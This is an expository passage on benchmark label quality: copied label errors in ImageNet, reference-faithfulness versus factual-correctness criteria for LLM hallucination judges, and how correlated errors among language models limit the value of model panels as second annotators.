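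Models influenced these new labels too. Six models proposed the candidates, and where all six agreed with the old label, the researchers kept it without asking annotators, so any error that all six had learned would have remained. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also describes this rule, which applied to just over half the images.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) later found the result we would expect from copying. An algorithm flagged 5,440 ImageNet images with suspicious labels, and crowd workers rejected the label for 2,916 of them. For images where the workers agreed on a different label, correcting the labels greatly changed the ranking of 34 models. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original, wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller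 ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had learned the labels' systematic errors more thoroughly.

The algorithm used another model's predictions to find those images, so a different model might have exposed different errors and produced a different ranking. The corrections were too few to change the models' order on the whole test set, so a benchmark's overall ranking can stay the same even when some models have learned its mistakes.

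### Matching a reference and being correct

New labels can be careful and consistent but still measure the wrong thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in tests of programs that detect false statements in models' answers. Researchers usually label an answer as hallucinated or not by having software compare it with a short reference answer.

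Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, and the reference answer is "Shakespeare". A model answers "William Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon". The birthplace is correct but isn't in the reference. Whether the answer counts as a hallucination depends on the criterion:

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support from the reference.
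- Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if any claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false.

Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.808. They then asked seven language models to label the answers under each criterion. The table gives three judges' agreement with the human labels, as a range over the three models that wrote the answers.

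| Judge | κ when told to check faithfulness | κ when told to check correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

On one model's 300 answers, GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness instructions rejected 144 that the person had accepted and accepted none that the person had rejected. Errors in only one direction suggest that GPT-5.4 was applying a different criterion rather than making random mistakes. Removing the extra details from answers reduced the rate of wrongly rejected answers from 52.9% to 23.2%, which supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels under both sets of instructions, so knowing that a judge is a strong model isn't enough to predict which criterion it will apply.

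Two human annotators who accept an answer only if the reference supports it could likewise agree on every answer and still reject hundreds of true ones. Faithfulness is the wrong criterion for a benchmark of factual errors, though it is right for a summary, which shouldn't add anything to its source.

In the word-meaning benchmark, all three lexicographers chose the same WordNet meaning for only 35.5% of the reviewed items. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, that figure rose to 63.1%, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 307 retained items rose from 66.1% to 87.0%. Merging meanings at random would have raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points, so only about half the improvement came from removing distinctions that people and models find hard. The merged meanings are the better criterion for claims that a model understands words in context, while the original meanings suit claims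 that it can apply WordNet's distinctions.

### Finding an independent second source

As in the table of wrongness and rudeness, a second set of labels is most useful when its errors are unrelated to anything the model learned from the first set.

For the forum benchmark, this means recruiting people who don't use the forum, since the regulars would bring the same dislike of anyone who mentions money. The instructions shouldn't ask who is "the asshole", because that wording may lead the new readers to adopt the forum's idea of blame even if they have never visited it. They should answer privately, because forum users can read earlier comments and know that others will judge their own. They should see neither the model's output nor the forum's verdict, and the researchers should choose the stories without using either.

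Suppose researchers draw 400 stories at random and ask 20 such people to judge each one. On 60 of the stories, most of the 20 readers disagree with the forum. If the model matches the forum on 45 of those 60 and the new readers on 15, it has learned verdicts that people outside the forum tend to reject. If the numbers are reversed, its agreement with the forum on the other stories is more likely to come from judging conduct. Some narrow majorities against the forum could be due to chance, so the researchers could repeat the count using only stories on which at least 15 of the 20 readers agreed.

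### Nine models with about two votes

Other models are a cheap source of second labels, but they have trained on much of the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of them adds. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 natural language inference items, each of which already had labels from 100 people. The majority of those people defined the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models is worth

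effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

Human annotators did better on this measure, with 5.79 effective votes. The comparison favours them, though, because the same group of people defined the correct answers. If most of them made the same mistake, that mistake became the label and didn't count as an error.

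Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

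Wrong labels could account for part of this. Suppose two models are marked wrong on the same 100 four-option questions, but 30 of the labels are wrong and both models gave the correct answer to those questions. They agree on all 30. If they choose at random among the three wrong options on the other 70, they agree on about 23 more, or about 53 of the 100 in total. The models would then appear to share many errors even though none of their real errors were related. Accurate models would show this effect most, because wrong labels make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

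Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Using simple classifiers on models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises that joint rate to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. The measured joint rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families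 did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Some shared errors are detectable without any labels. If two models both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller, they must share a mistake. But this check can't find an error when both models accept only the false claim.

The leading models also agreed with one another more than the lexicographers did. On the 307 items, the average kappa was 0.788 between models, 0.600 between lexicographers and 0.549 between a model and a lexicographer. For "negotiation" in the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", all three models chose the meaning "talks", which was also the old label, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating.

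Philippov and colleagues checked the 4,554 unreviewed labels with five model families that had not been used in the selection, instead of drawing a random sample. All five disagreed with the label on only 16 items, and at least four did on 51. These low counts are reassuring only if the models' errors are independent. If all five had learned the same wrong label from the web, they would all agree with it, and both counts would miss the item.
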